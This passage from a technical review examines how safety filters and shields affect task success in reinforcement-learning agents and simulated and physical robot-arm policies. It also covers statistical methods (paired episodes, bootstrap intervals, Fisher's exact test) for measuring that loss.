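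Withdrawing the restriction gradually during training also helps. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* compares two ways of switching a shield off partway through training. Averaged over six tasks, agents that lost the shield suddenly had 502 violations in 5,000 episodes after learning, agents whose shield became steadily less likely to act had 5, and agents that never had a shield had 1,023.

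More recent results are also mixed. Haroon and colleagues report that removing their shield shortened the average interval between control updates by a factor of 1.27 to 1.84. Yet their SAC agents never triggered the shield in testing, so they no longer needed it.

The retrained policy's dependence on the restriction does not invalidate the bound on adaptation loss, because the bound uses that policy's return with the restriction on. Dependence matters if the operator later lifts the restriction and keeps the retrained policy. A policy that was not retrained avoids this problem because it goes back to behaving as it did before the restriction.

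### A guarantee that covers trained policies only

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, offer a training method, SAILR, with a limit on how far its result can fall short. A backup policy takes over whenever the agent's action would be riskier than the backup's by more than a set margin. The agent learns in an altered version of the problem, in which every such override ends the episode with a penalty. Let $\hat\pi$ be a policy whose return in the altered problem is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. Then, for any comparison policy $\pi_c$,

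$$J(\pi_c)-J(\hat\pi)\le\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,P(\pi_c)+\varepsilon.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and $P(\pi_c)$ is the probability, with later steps weighted less, that the rule would override $\pi_c$ at some point. The natural choice of $\pi_c$ for comparison is the best policy that satisfies the safety constraint. If the rule would never override that policy, the first term is zero and SAILR's policy performs within $\varepsilon$ of it.

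With $\gamma=0.99$, the highest possible return is 100, and a 1% chance of an override adds 2 to the limit. At 50% the limit reaches 100, which is useless because the returns of any two policies differ by at most 100. A rule that often overrides good behaviour therefore loses the guarantee.

A fixed policy was not trained on the altered problem, so its return there may be far below the best possible. The delivery robot, for instance, would end 98% of its trips with a penalty. The inequality still holds if $\varepsilon$ is large enough to cover that shortfall, but the bound is then too loose to be useful. The inequality also applies to the return with the overrides switched off, whereas the operator of a fixed policy needs the return with them on.

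### How the deadline changes the loss

Hamilton and colleagues allowed up to 1,000 one-second steps for docking. A craft flying at the speed limit needs about 253 seconds to come within 20 metres from a distance of 100, and 363 seconds from 150. The limit therefore slows docking but need not prevent it. If the episodes had ended after 300 steps, no craft starting more than about 120 metres away could have docked without breaking the limit, and part of the loss in success would have been unavoidable.

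Carr and colleagues found this kind of effect in a task called Refuel. A rover crosses a small grid with only noisy information about its position and battery. Every move uses energy, the rover can recharge at stations, and an empty battery ends the episode. The shield makes the rover back up and recharge just before it might stray too far from a station, so it may need several attempts to cross. An agent trained without the shield risks running out, and in many episodes it reaches the goal in under 13 steps.

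When episodes were very short, the unshielded agent did better because the shielded one never reached the goal. The gap narrowed as episodes got longer, since the shielded agent had more chances to reach the goal through a lucky sequence of moves. Each agent had trained under the conditions in which it was tested, so the gap mainly reflects how much the shield reduces performance even after a policy has adapted to it.

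For a fixed policy, the deadline can also change which kind of loss dominates. The delivery robot's figures, with resampling as the replacement rule, are exact:

| Deadline in steps | On time before the block | Restricted optimum | On time after the block | Unavoidable loss, points | Adaptation loss, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90% | 0% | 0% | 90 | 0 |
| 4 | 97% | 100% | 0% | −3 | 100 |
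| 12 | 100% | 100% | 59% | 0 | 41 |
| 40 | 100% | 100% | 98% | 0 | 2 |

With a deadline of three steps, no permitted route is fast enough, so retraining would not help. With a deadline of four, the ramp is just fast enough, and a retrained robot would never be late. The restricted robot's success rate is zero in both cases, and only the restricted optimum differs between them. With a deadline of 40 steps, an operator who looks only at completion might conclude that the block is nearly harmless, although trips have become much longer on average.

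When performance is measured by time, the share of episodes that never finish should be reported separately. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Reorientation with Pointing Keep-Out Constraint* (2026) tests an agent with and without a filter that stops a spacecraft from pointing into a forbidden zone. Some runs never settled on the new orientation, and the plots show them at 200 seconds. That is fine for a plot, but an average that treated 200 seconds as their settling time could badly understate the delay.

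### Repairing the rule moves the optimum

Unavoidable loss depends on how the rule is written, so a narrower rule can reduce it. Suppose the robot's stairs are dangerous only when wet, which happens one day in five, and the robot can tell when they are wet. Blocking them only on wet days raises the restricted optimum from 16 to 17.6. Without any change to the policy, the unavoidable loss falls from 1.76 to 0.16 and the adaptation loss from 9 to about 2.

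Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, automate this kind of repair. One of their two cases is Minepump, where an agent controls a pump that keeps a mine from flooding. The rules require the pump to run after high water and to stay off after methane, because pumping could ignite the gas. The designers assumed that high water and methane never occur together. In the tests they do, and then no action satisfies both rules, so no policy can obey the restriction and there is no restricted optimum.

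The system detects the broken assumption and looks for a weaker one that fits what happened. If no controller could then satisfy all the rules, it weakens the rules too. In Minepump, the weakened rule requires the pump to run after high water only if there is no methane. The shield then enforces the repaired rules on an agent trained under the old ones.

With the repair, the agent obeyed the repaired rules in every test and had an average reward of −765. A prewritten controller built from the same rules also obeyed them but averaged −1,018. The best average reward possible under these rules is therefore at least −765, so replacing the agent with that controller would lose at least 253 points that the rules don't require losing. An agent with no shield averaged −672 but broke the rules in every test.

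The second case is the Atari game Seaquest, in which a submarine has to reach divers at various depths without running out of oxygen. The original shield assumed that oxygen falls by one unit per step. In the tests, oxygen falls twice as fast once it reaches a certain level. The repair corrects the oxygen model, drops the requirement to reach depths the submarine can no longer reach safely, and keeps the ban on running out of oxygen.

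| Shield in Seaquest | Reward in training | Reward in the changed game | Rules satisfied in the changed game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rules throughout | 224 | 0 | 0% |
| Original rules, repaired during the test | 225 | 59 | 100% |
| Repaired rules throughout | 262 | 76 | 100% |

The last two rows approximate the comparison an operator wants, between a policy subjected to the new rules only after training and one trained under them. The 17-point difference would be an estimated lower bound on the adaptation loss, but with five seeds per group and standard errors of 20 and 14 points, it could easily be due to chance.

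A repair can raise or lower the restricted optimum. Dropping a requirement allows more behaviour, so the optimum can only rise or stay the same. If the repair drops an assumption about the environment, the optimum can only fall or stay the same, because the shield must guard against more possibilities and may block actions it used to allow. Both changes happened at once in Seaquest, where the submarine no longer has to reach every diver but has to surface earlier.

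## Robot arms in simulation: paired episodes with and without a safety filter

In the docking study, comparisons between separately trained agents could be off by 20 points or more. Testing one fixed policy with and without a restriction avoids that problem, but luck still affects which episodes go well. A simulator can remove much of this luck by running each episode once with the restriction and once without, using the same starting state and random numbers.

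A vision-language-action policy takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the cup in the bowl", and outputs movements for a robot arm. It learns mostly by imitating recorded demonstrations, and one model can carry out many tasks. In *Detecting Is Not Choosing*, Bolla (2026) added a safety filter to several of these policies without retraining them. The main results are for π0.5, a model from the company Physical Intelligence, on LIBERO-10, ten simulated tabletop tasks with several stages each.

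### A filter that looks half a second ahead

π0.5 outputs its actions in chunks of ten, which cover half a second. The arm executes five of them and then asks for a new chunk. Since the policy is random, sampling it 16 times gives 16 candidate chunks, and the first is the one it would execute without a filter. At each decision, the filter does the following:

1. Save the simulator's state, run the first candidate for ten steps and restore the state.
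2. If the run breaks no safety rule, execute that candidate.
3. Otherwise, simulate the other 15 and choose the one with the fewest violations.
4. If all 16 break a rule, also simulate two fallback motions. One lifts the arm by about 2 cm, and the other also moves it about 1.2 cm away from the nearest object that isn't part of the task. Choose a fallback if it causes fewer violations.

The replacement rule is therefore a selective form of resampling, with a very simple backup controller for when resampling fails.

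An episode counts as unsafe if an object that isn't part of the task moves more than 5 mm, a contact force exceeds 200 newtons, the arm hits itself, or a carried object tilts too far. Most of these thresholds come from *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which uses 5 mm to separate pushing an object from touching it and takes 200 newtons from a standard for contact between robots and people. In its tests across LIBERO's four standard sets of tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 96.6% of episodes but kept to the safety rules in only 77.6%.

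On LIBERO-10, Bolla's score allows a tilt of up to 30 degrees, but the filter still predicts violations at 15 degrees, so it blocks some movements that the score allows.

### Success falls and safe success rises

Bolla ran 200 pairs of episodes on LIBERO-10. The filter changed 4.9% of decisions. The published rates imply these counts:

| Outcome | Policy alone | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Completes the task safely | 124 | 163 |
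| Completes the task with a violation | 52 | 3 |
| Fails without a violation | 17 | 25 |
| Fails with a violation | 7 | 9 |

With the filter, the share of safe episodes rose from 70.5% to 94.0%. The overall success rate fell from 88% to 83%, but the share of episodes that succeeded without a violation rose from 62.0% to 81.5%. Most of the episodes that had succeeded with a violation evidently still succeeded when the filter prevented it.

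Safety improved in all eight combinations of policy and benchmark that Bolla tested. The 5-point drop in success was the largest change, and success in the other seven changed by no more than three points. Because the drop is the largest of eight results, chance probably exaggerated it somewhat.

### Why pairing narrows the interval

Each filtered episode has an unfiltered partner with the same task, object layout and sampling noise. If the filter never changes a decision, the two runs should be identical. Only pairs with different outcomes contribute to the estimated effect. Of the 200 pairs, 50 were safe only with the filter and 3 were safe only without it, a net gain of 47 safe episodes, or 23.5 percentage points.

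Bolla doesn't give the corresponding counts for success, but an example shows what they probably were. Successes fell from 176 to 166. Suppose the filter broke ten successful episodes and fixed no failed ones. With $n$ pairs, of which the filter fixes $f$ and breaks $b$, the standard error of the change is

$$\sqrt{\frac1n\left[\frac{f+b}{n}-\left(\frac{f-b}{n}\right)^2\right]}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{200}\left[0.05-0.0025\right]}=0.0154.$$

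The 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors either side of −5 points, or −8 to −2. Bolla's published interval is also −8 to −2, so the real counts were probably close to these.

With independent runs, the standard error would combine the uncertainty of both success rates:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.88\times0.12}{200}+\frac{0.83\times0.17}{200}}=0.035.$$

The interval would then run from −11.9 to +1.9 points, and the operator couldn't tell whether the filter reduced success. Matching the precision of the paired test would take about 1,040 independent episodes with the filter and as many without it.

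Pairing helps only if partners tend to have the same outcome. If they were unrelated, we would expect about 30 broken episodes and 20 fixed ones. The net change would still be −5 points, but the paired interval would be as wide as the independent one. In general, as Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, shows,

$$\operatorname{Var}_{\text{paired}}=\operatorname{Var}_{\text{independent}}-\frac{2}{n}\operatorname{Cov}(Y_1,Y_0),$$

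where $Y_1$ and $Y_0$ are the outcomes with and without the change. A negative covariance makes pairing worse than independent runs. A filter that rarely acts is a favourable case, because it leaves many pairs identical. The delivery robot with its 12-step deadline is an unfavourable one. Almost every delivery was on time before the block, so there was no variation for the pairing to cancel.

The intervals also roughly indicate which successes the filter broke. The interval for safe success, 13.5 to 25.5 points, is consistent with about three to five episodes changing from safe success to another outcome. If the filter broke about ten successes in all, at least half of them had probably involved a violation when run without the filter.

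### Checking that the pairs really match

The two episodes in a pair should differ only because of the filter. Bolla tested this by running the lookahead while always executing the policy's own choice. Across 200 pairs, the success outcome never differed between the two episodes, and the safety outcome differed in one pair. In pairs where the recorded movements diverged, the first difference appeared in a rendered image.

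Other setups are noisier. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026) changed the position of a wrist camera that one of its policies doesn't use, and 30 of 2,000 episodes still had a different outcome. The net change was only four successes, so comparing averages would hardly have shown these changes. An easy way to measure this noise is to run the filter without letting it change any actions and count how many outcomes still differ.

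The pairing worked less well on RoboCasa, a benchmark of simulated kitchen tasks. The first decision matched in only 107 of 150 pairs, and Bolla analysed just those. Dropping the other pairs shouldn't bias the comparison, because their mismatch arose before the filter could have affected the episode. But the remaining pairs are unevenly split across the three tasks, with 47 from one, 44 from another and 16 from the third. The combined safety gain of 30.8 points depends heavily on that mix, because one task gained 51 points and the other two gained 14 and 19.

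### Resampling groups of related episodes

Bolla's intervals come from a bootstrap, which imitates repeating the experiment by resampling its results. *Task Convergent Flow Matching for Generative Robotics* (2026) describes the paired version. A computer draws episode numbers at random with replacement, such as 2, 2, 5, 1, and uses the same numbers for both versions of the robot's software. It recalculates the difference between them, repeats this thousands of times and reports the range of the middle 95% of the results.

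If some pairs are related, drawing them one at a time makes the interval too narrow. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that the standard error on a reading test for language models tripled after accounting for questions that shared a passage. Bolla therefore draws groups of pairs that share a task and layout. On LIBERO-Spatial, another set of LIBERO tasks, each group has two pairs with different sampling noise. LIBERO-10 has only one pair per layout, so grouping has no effect there.

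The LIBERO-10 interval thus describes what might happen with new layouts of the same ten tasks, which is enough if the robot will only do those tasks. To generalise to other tasks, the bootstrap has to draw whole tasks. *VLA-Retain* (2026) does this with 40 families of LIBERO tasks, keeping every episode in each family it draws. Drawing whole tasks can make the interval much wider. For the RoboCasa safety gain, the interval is 23.4 to 39.3 points if the three tasks are fixed, and 10.5 to 52.7 points if whole tasks are drawn.

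Even the wider interval is probably too narrow with so few tasks. In a simulation for *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for data-analysis agents, nominal 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true value 91% of the time with 12 groups and 92% with 15. Intervals based on the t distribution, which allows for the small number of groups, contained it 93% to 95% of the time.

### Which part of the filter does the work

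The filter can replace an unsafe chunk with another of the policy's candidates or with a fallback, and Bolla tested each method separately on the same π0.5 episodes. One version ranked the policy's candidates but had no fallbacks. The other tried the fallbacks as soon as it predicted a violation, without checking other candidates.

| Version, LIBERO-10 | Safety compared with the full filter, points | Success compared with the policy alone, points |
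|---|---|---|
| Full filter | 0 | −5 |
| Fallbacks without ranking | −3.5 | −7 |
| Ranking without fallbacks | −9.5 | not reported |

Fallbacks alone provide most of the safety gain, but they reduce success by 7 points instead of 5. This may be because a fallback interrupts the task, while another candidate still attempts it. The 2-point difference is four episodes in 200, though, and may be due to chance. The safety shortfall without ranking could also be due to chance, since its interval runs from a shortfall of 8 points to an advantage of half a point.

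Running the filter with a part removed gives a better estimate of what that part contributes than counting how often it acts. Of the 50 episodes that the full filter fixed, 48 involved switching to another candidate, and only two relied on fallbacks alone. The test without ranking shows that fallbacks could have fixed most of these episodes too, so the counts overstate how much the fixes depended on switching.

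Fallbacks are necessary because the policy often generates no safe action. In 44% of the LIBERO-10 decisions where the first candidate was unsafe, none of the 64 candidates was safe. Sampling more candidates helps little in these states because the policy assigns almost no probability to safe movements.

Small edits to the policy's first candidate looked much more promising. At 171 decisions where 64 samples had failed, the edits produced a safe option in 77% of cases, compared with 6% for drawing 64 more samples. But when Bolla used the edits instead of the fallbacks in complete episodes, the share of safe episodes changed by −1 point, with an interval from −4 to +2. This test detected no improvement in safety, though the filter already kept 93% of episodes safe.

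These tests compare replacement rules, but they can't show how much of the 5-point loss is unavoidable and how much is adaptation loss. The best success rate possible under the filter is between the 83% that π0.5 achieved and 100%, so the unavoidable loss is between −12 and 5 points and the adaptation loss is between 0 and 17 points.

### What a physical robot would lack

The filter predicts the future by running an exact copy of the simulated world, which no physical robot has. Bolla tested how much this matters by adding random errors to the object positions that the filter reads. A median error of about 3 mm removed 34% of the safety gain on LIBERO-10 and 70% on LIBERO-Spatial.

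Learned models were poor substitutes for the simulator. The best scored 0.86 at telling dangerous situations from safe ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the models scored only 0.55 to 0.56 at telling safe candidates from unsafe ones in the same situation. A filter built on such a model would detect dangerous situations but choose the replacement almost at random, so its effect on success could be quite different from the 5 points measured with the exact simulator.

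The filter is also too slow. On Bolla's hardware, a check took 0.3 to 0.4 seconds on average when the first candidate was safe and 5 to 8 seconds when it wasn't. The arm moves for 0.25 seconds between decisions, so if it waited for every check, it would spend more time waiting than moving, even in episodes where the filter never intervened. The simulation pauses during the checks, so the success rates don't include this delay.

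Bolla's restriction also differs from a ban on a named action, such as using the stairs. It blocks any action that the simulator predicts will break a rule within the next half second, so the same arm movement can be allowed in one situation and blocked in another. A shadow run would therefore need the simulator as well as the logged actions. The filter still allows some violations, because it executes the least bad option when every option breaks a rule. A ban on a particular movement, such as reaching across the table, might make some tasks impossible, and the LIBERO-10 results don't show how much such a ban would reduce π0.5's performance.

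### When collisions cause the failures

On SafeLIBERO, filters have often increased task success. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced this benchmark, which adds obstacles to 16 LIBERO tasks, either close to the target object or in the arm's path. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) used it to test π0.5 with two filters that slightly adjust the arm's movements. One protects the whole arm and anything it is holding. The other, from *VLSA*, protects only the gripper end of the arm, and from only one obstacle.

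| Task set | Success, no filter | Success, whole-arm filter | Success, gripper filter | Safe success, no filter | Safe success, whole-arm filter | Safe success, gripper filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 57.8% | 72.2% | 73.8% | 19.2% | 66.5% | 59.8% |
| Goal | 49.8% | 57.8% | 85.2% | 20.0% | 53.2% | 76.8% |
| Object | 49.5% | 39.0% | 68.2% | 20.8% | 38.2% | 55.0% |
| Long | 39.5% | 53.0% | 45.0% | 13.2% | 50.2% | 26.0% |
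| All | 49.1% | 55.5% | 68.1% | 18.3% | 52.1% | 54.4% |

The whole-arm filter reduced the share of episodes with a collision from 76.9% to 8.8%, and the gripper filter reduced it to 27.0%. The two filters still had about the same rate of safe success, because the whole-arm filter left more tasks unfinished.

The results probably differ from those on LIBERO-10 because violations affect the rest of the episode differently. On LIBERO-10, the unfiltered policy succeeded in 88% of both safe and unsafe episodes, so preventing violations could hardly increase success. On SafeLIBERO, the unfiltered policy succeeded in 79% of episodes without a collision and only 40% of those with one. Harder scenes may account for part of that gap, but Hu and colleagues also saw the arm knock over obstacles that then hid the target.

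A policy can avoid collisions and still fail its task. Success in collision-free episodes fell from 79% to 57% with the whole-arm filter, partly because these episodes included the harder scenes. Hu and colleagues found that their filter could push the arm into positions rarely seen in training, such as unusually high ones, from which the policy failed to recover. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) describes the same problem and uses diverse demonstrations to make the policy more robust to a filter's interventions. In the Object tasks, where the whole-arm filter reduced success by 10.5 points, Wilkinson and colleagues saw the policy leave its path and then try to pick up an object that the filter blocked it from touching.

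If the episodes are independent, the interval for the difference runs from about −17 to −4 points, so that drop is too large to attribute to chance. But the 400 episodes in each task set come from only eight scenarios, so the uncertainty is probably greater.

Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, tested another filter with π0.5 on SafeLIBERO. It uses the policy's internal attention to identify the object the arm is reaching for and treats everything else as an obstacle. Averaged over the scenarios with fixed obstacles, success rose from 56% to 69% with the filter, collisions fell from 82% to 27%, and safe success rose from 16% to 57%. In additional scenarios with moving obstacles, success was 69% both with and without the filter, while safe success rose from 21% to 56%.

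The Long tasks also show why filtered and unfiltered success rates should come from the same experiment. Park and colleagues' filter reduced success from 53% to 42%, while Wilkinson and colleagues' whole-arm filter increased it from 39.5% to 53%. The unfiltered rates differ even though the policy and tasks are the same, probably because the two groups ran the arm at different control rates and Wilkinson and colleagues changed the criteria for success. Comparing Park and colleagues' unfiltered rate with Wilkinson and colleagues' filtered rate, both 53%, would suggest that the whole-arm filter had no effect.

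## Robot arms in the laboratory: the same filter on differently trained policies

The tests with simulated filters did not show how much of the lost success a better-prepared policy would recover. *Intervention-Robust VLA* partly answers this with a physical arm. The researchers trained several versions of two vision-language-action policies, π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T N1.5, and tested them under the same safety filter. One task is to put a sponge into a basket and the other is to close a drawer, always with an obstacle on the direct path.

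### The smallest correction that keeps the arm clear

Hu and colleagues built the filter to protect the gripper end of the arm. A detector finds the obstacle in the camera image, and depth readings give its position. The filter then fits an ellipsoid around the obstacle and another around the gripper, and computes the gap between them.

In the simplest case the obstacle stands still and the gripper moves exactly as commanded. Let $a$ be the velocity the policy commands, $h$ the gap, and $n$ the direction pointing straight away from the obstacle. The filter executes the velocity $\tilde a$ that solves

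$$\min_{\tilde a}\ \lVert\tilde a-a\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad n\cdot\tilde a\ \ge\ -\alpha h .$$

The constraint caps the speed of approach at $\alpha$ times the gap, so the gripper has to slow down as it gets closer. The solution removes only the excess:

$$\tilde a=a+\max(0,\,-n\cdot a-\alpha h)\,n .$$

In their simulations, Hu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 10 per second. With a gap of 1 cm, the gripper may approach at no more than 10 cm per second. If the policy commands 30 cm per second towards the obstacle and 5 cm per second to the left, the filter cuts the forward speed to 10 cm per second and leaves the leftward speed unchanged. As the gap shrinks, the forward motion slows and the leftward motion continues, so the gripper slides along the obstacle. The filter doesn't plan a way round. If the command points exactly at the obstacle, the smallest correction is to slow down,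 and the gripper comes to a halt in front of it.

### Where the correction takes the arm

The policy chooses every action in a chunk from the arm's position at the start of the chunk. Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, points out that a fixed policy doesn't observe the filter's corrections until it produces its next chunk. The actions in *Intervention-Robust VLA* are displacements, so if the filter pushes the gripper 3 cm sideways partway through a chunk, the remaining actions move it along a path 3 cm from the intended one.

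The next chunk starts from a camera image and joint angles that may resemble nothing in the demonstrations. The policy's output there is a guess, and a bad guess takes the arm somewhere still less familiar. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, study how bad this can get. They call errors exponentially compounding if, over $T$ steps,

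$$\text{error when the policy runs}\ \gtrsim\ C^{T}\times\text{error on the demonstrations},\qquad C>1 .$$

With $C=1.05$, a hundred steps multiply the error by about 130. Earlier work that Zhang and colleagues build on proved that in some control problems no learning method can avoid this growth using only the expert's own trajectories. They prove that adding noise to the expert's actions while recording some demonstrations prevents it under certain conditions, because the recordings then include recoveries from slightly wrong positions. Their theory covers errors that start small, but a filter can move an arm much further than such noise would.

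They also prove that executing actions in chunks can stop errors from compounding when the underlying system is stable. Chunking may therefore help a policy that runs without a filter but hinder one that a filter keeps correcting.

### Success with and without the filter

Every policy in the main comparison trained on 200 demonstrations per task. Fifty were direct movements to the goal, and the other 150 came in one of three kinds:

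- *Ordinary*: more direct movements, with obstacles in view but out of the way.
- *Varied paths*: curved movements and movements offset to the left or right, with no obstacles.
- *Avoidance*: movements above, to the left or to the right of an obstacle that blocks the direct path.

Each success rate comes from 20 runs.

| Task and model | Ordinary, no filter | Ordinary, filter | Varied paths, filter | Avoidance, filter |
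|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponge, π0.5 | 30% | 5% | 65% | 75% |
| Sponge, GR00T | 35% | 40% | 75% | 75% |
| Drawer, π0.5 | 45% | 5% | 75% | 90% |
| Drawer, GR00T | 70% | 40% | 70% | 90% |

Every unfiltered run in the table hit the obstacle, and no filtered run did. The filter therefore raised the ordinary policies' safe success rate from zero to 5% or 40%, even where it lowered their plain success rate.

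The two models also responded very differently to the same filter after the same kind of training. Over both tasks, the ordinary π0.5 finished 2 of 40 filtered runs and the ordinary GR00T finished 16, so a loss measured on one model poorly predicts the loss on another.

### Most of the loss is adaptation loss

The filtered success rates give a lower bound on the restricted optimum, as retrained policies did for the docking spacecraft. The best rate under the filter was 75% on the sponge task and 90% on the drawer task, so some policy can do at least that well without hitting the obstacle. This splits the ordinary policies' losses, in percentage points, as follows:

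| Task and model | Total loss | Adaptation loss, at least | Unavoidable loss, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponge, π0.5 | 25 | 70 | −45 |
| Sponge, GR00T | −5 | 35 | −40 |
| Drawer, π0.5 | 40 | 85 | −45 |
| Drawer, GR00T | 30 | 50 | −20 |

The adaptation loss is larger than the total loss in every row because the unavoidable loss is negative. The unfiltered policies did badly with an obstacle in the way, and a policy that goes round it can do better. With the filter on, the drawer can still be closed 90% of the time, which an operator could not tell from π0.5's fall from 45% to 5% alone.

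The researchers attribute the gain to wider coverage. They prove that if the extra demonstrations resemble filtered runs more than the ordinary ones do, adding them brings the whole training set closer to filtered runs. In the proof, they treat the states that filtered runs visit as fixed, but retraining the policy changes those states. They also didn't measure how close any of the training sets came to filtered runs, so the case for this explanation rests on the experiments.

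Some of the retrained policies' success with the filter may come from needing fewer corrections, and some from coping better with the corrections they get. In sponge runs without the filter, the π0.5 policy trained on varied paths avoided the obstacle 80% of the time and the one trained on avoidance 65%, while the ordinary policy never did. The filter may therefore have had much less to correct in the retrained policies. Counts of its interventions would help to separate the two explanations, but the study doesn't report them. The bound on adaptation loss holds either way.

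The retrained policies' ability to cope with the filter's corrections probably explains part of their advantage. With obstacles of unfamiliar size, type or position, the share of unfiltered runs without a collision fell to 50% for policies trained on varied paths and 35% for those trained on avoidance. With the filter on, both still beat the ordinary policy by at least 20 points in every one of these tests.

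The varied-path result is the most useful for an operator who expects to add restrictions later, because those demonstrations contained no obstacles and could be collected without knowing what the hazard would be. With only 50 further demonstrations instead of 150, π0.5's filtered success on the sponge task was 50% for varied paths and 60% for avoidance, compared with 5% for ordinary training. The benefit also carried over between tasks. A π0.5 policy trained on 100 avoidance demonstrations of the sponge task and 100 ordinary demonstrations of the drawer task closed the drawer in 65% of filtered runs.

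### What twenty runs can show

In 20 runs, a success rate of 5% is a single success. Fisher's exact test gives the probability that chance alone would divide the successes between two groups at least this unevenly. For the ordinary policies with and without the filter, the two-sided results are:

| Task and model | Successes without filter | Successes with filter | Fisher $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponge, π0.5 | 6 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 0.09 |
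| Sponge, GR00T | 7 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 1.0 |
| Drawer, π0.5 | 9 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 0.008 |
| Drawer, GR00T | 14 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 0.11 |

Of the individual task results, only π0.5's on the drawer task is clear. Across both tasks, π0.5's plain successes fell from 15 of 40 without the filter to 2 of 40 with it ($p$ about 0.0007), so the filter almost certainly caused a drop. GR00T's 30-point drop on the drawer task could still be due to chance.

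The adaptation loss is easier to detect because it is so large. With the filter on, π0.5 succeeded in 1 of 20 trials of the sponge task after ordinary training and 15 of 20 after avoidance training. That is a difference of 70 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 41 to 84. The evidence for GR00T is again weaker on this task, where 8 successes against 15 gives a $p$ of 0.05. None of these figures accounts for random variation in training, which made batches of docking agents differ by 20 points or more.

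Such small samples are normal in robotics. According to *PhAIL* (2026), a benchmark run on real robots, most studies use 10 to 20 runs, but estimating one success rate to within 5 percentage points takes about 380. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) reports that estimating it to within 10 points takes about 100 runs. With 20 runs, the margin is up to 20 points either way.

Percentages without counts don't show how uncertain a comparison is. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) compares two policies that succeeded in 83% (15 of 18) and 65% (11 of 17) of attempts. Fisher's exact test on these counts gives $p = 0.26$. With ten times as many runs, the same percentages would leave almost no doubt that the policies differ.

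Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, found that scores for progress through a task distinguish policies in fewer runs than counts of complete successes. *Intervention-Robust VLA* reports progress scores, with credit for steps such as reaching the sponge and grasping it. On the sponge task, the filter lowered the ordinary π0.5 policy's average score from 0.38 to 0.13. A standard t-test gives a $p$ of about 0.03 for this drop, compared with 0.09 for the success counts, although the test is only approximate with so few runs.

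Snyder and colleagues also provide a test that remains valid if the operator checks the results after every run and stops once the evidence is strong enough. Using Fisher's test this way would produce too many false alarms. Their test needed up to 70% fewer runs than a test with the number of runs fixed in advance.

In Agarwal's physical experiment, a different arm, also running π0.5, did four placement tasks four times each with a filter and four times each without. It touched the hazard in 3 of 16 filtered runs and 11 of 16 unfiltered ones, a difference unlikely to be due to chance ($p$ about 0.01). It completed the placement in 11 filtered runs and 13 unfiltered ones, and the interval for that change runs from a loss of about 40 percentage points to a gain of 17. The sample was therefore large enough to detect the drop in hazard contact but too small to constrain the loss in completion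 much.

A result like this is easily misread as "no significant loss". In simulation, where it is easy to do many runs, Agarwal tested separately whether the filter changed the success rate and whether any change was smaller than 3 percentage points in either direction. Success went from 62.9% to 61.4% with the filter. The first test showed no clear loss, and the second did not establish that the loss was under 3 points.

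### Braking instead of deflecting

A filter can also keep the arm out of unfamiliar positions by never pushing it off its path. The filter in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* turns each chunk of actions into a timed path and repeatedly checks whether the arm could still stop safely, however a nearby object moves within its speed limits. If the check fails, the arm brakes along the same path and continues when the way is clear. In the physical experiments, the policies received camera images and joint angles but no speeds, so their inputs were much the same whether the arm moved slowly or quickly.

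The study reports that braking beat deflection by up to 68 percentage points in task success. Averaged over three simulated tasks, success was 72% with braking and 4% with a deflecting filter of the same general kind as Hu and colleagues'.

The 72% also comes from a version of the braking filter that allows gentle contact, while the deflecting filter had to avoid it. With contact forbidden for both, braking scored 69%, which is 65 points higher than deflection. On the physical arm, which sorted blocks while a person reached into the same space, braking succeeded in 80% of 30 runs and deflection in 43%. The study's figure of 37% for this comparison is also a difference in percentage points. In relative terms, braking did about 85% better. Fisher's test gives $p = 0.007$.

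Braking itself barely changed task success. The physical policies averaged 79% without the filter and 80% with it, while their safe success rose from zero to 80%. The braking filter controls the arm's joints, but the policy in simulation had been trained to command the gripper's position. Converting between the two reduced average success from 91% to 70% before the filter had braked once. An operator adding this restriction would also lose performance to the conversion, so the comparison has to start from the system as it ran before the conversion.

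Braking cannot work if the obstacle stays where it is. The robot in Jin and colleagues' grid world stopped for good for this reason, and the obstacles in the sponge and drawer tasks would also stop a braking arm for good. The braking study was designed for moving objects and leaves stationary ones to future work. Stopping also has to be safe. The study treats a person bumping into a motionless arm as harmless, but that would be wrong if the person were carrying a full glass.

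*RAIL* (Jung, Anthony and colleagues, 2024) tested a filter that stops the robot whenever it cannot verify the policy's plan. After a stop, a random policy sometimes still gets round a stationary obstacle, because its next plan may take a different route. The policies that performed best without the filter succeeded less often with it, in some cases because they had succeeded by breaking the safety rules. Some weaker policies completed more tasks safely with the filter, by routes they had not found on their own.

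### Testing recovery before adding the filter

A policy's success rate from normal starting positions doesn't show how well it will cope after a correction. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RoboRecover*, replayed recorded actions in a simulator until something had gone wrong, such as a lost grip, then let a policy try to finish the task. One policy succeeded in 98.8% of normal runs and 48.0% of these recovery attempts, while π0.5 succeeded in 94.2% and 64.4%. Li and colleagues kept only scenarios that four reference policies, including these two, solved in 10% to 90% of trials, so the recovery rates depend on that selection. Even so, the reversed ranking is a reason not to choose a policy for filtered use by its ordinary success rate.

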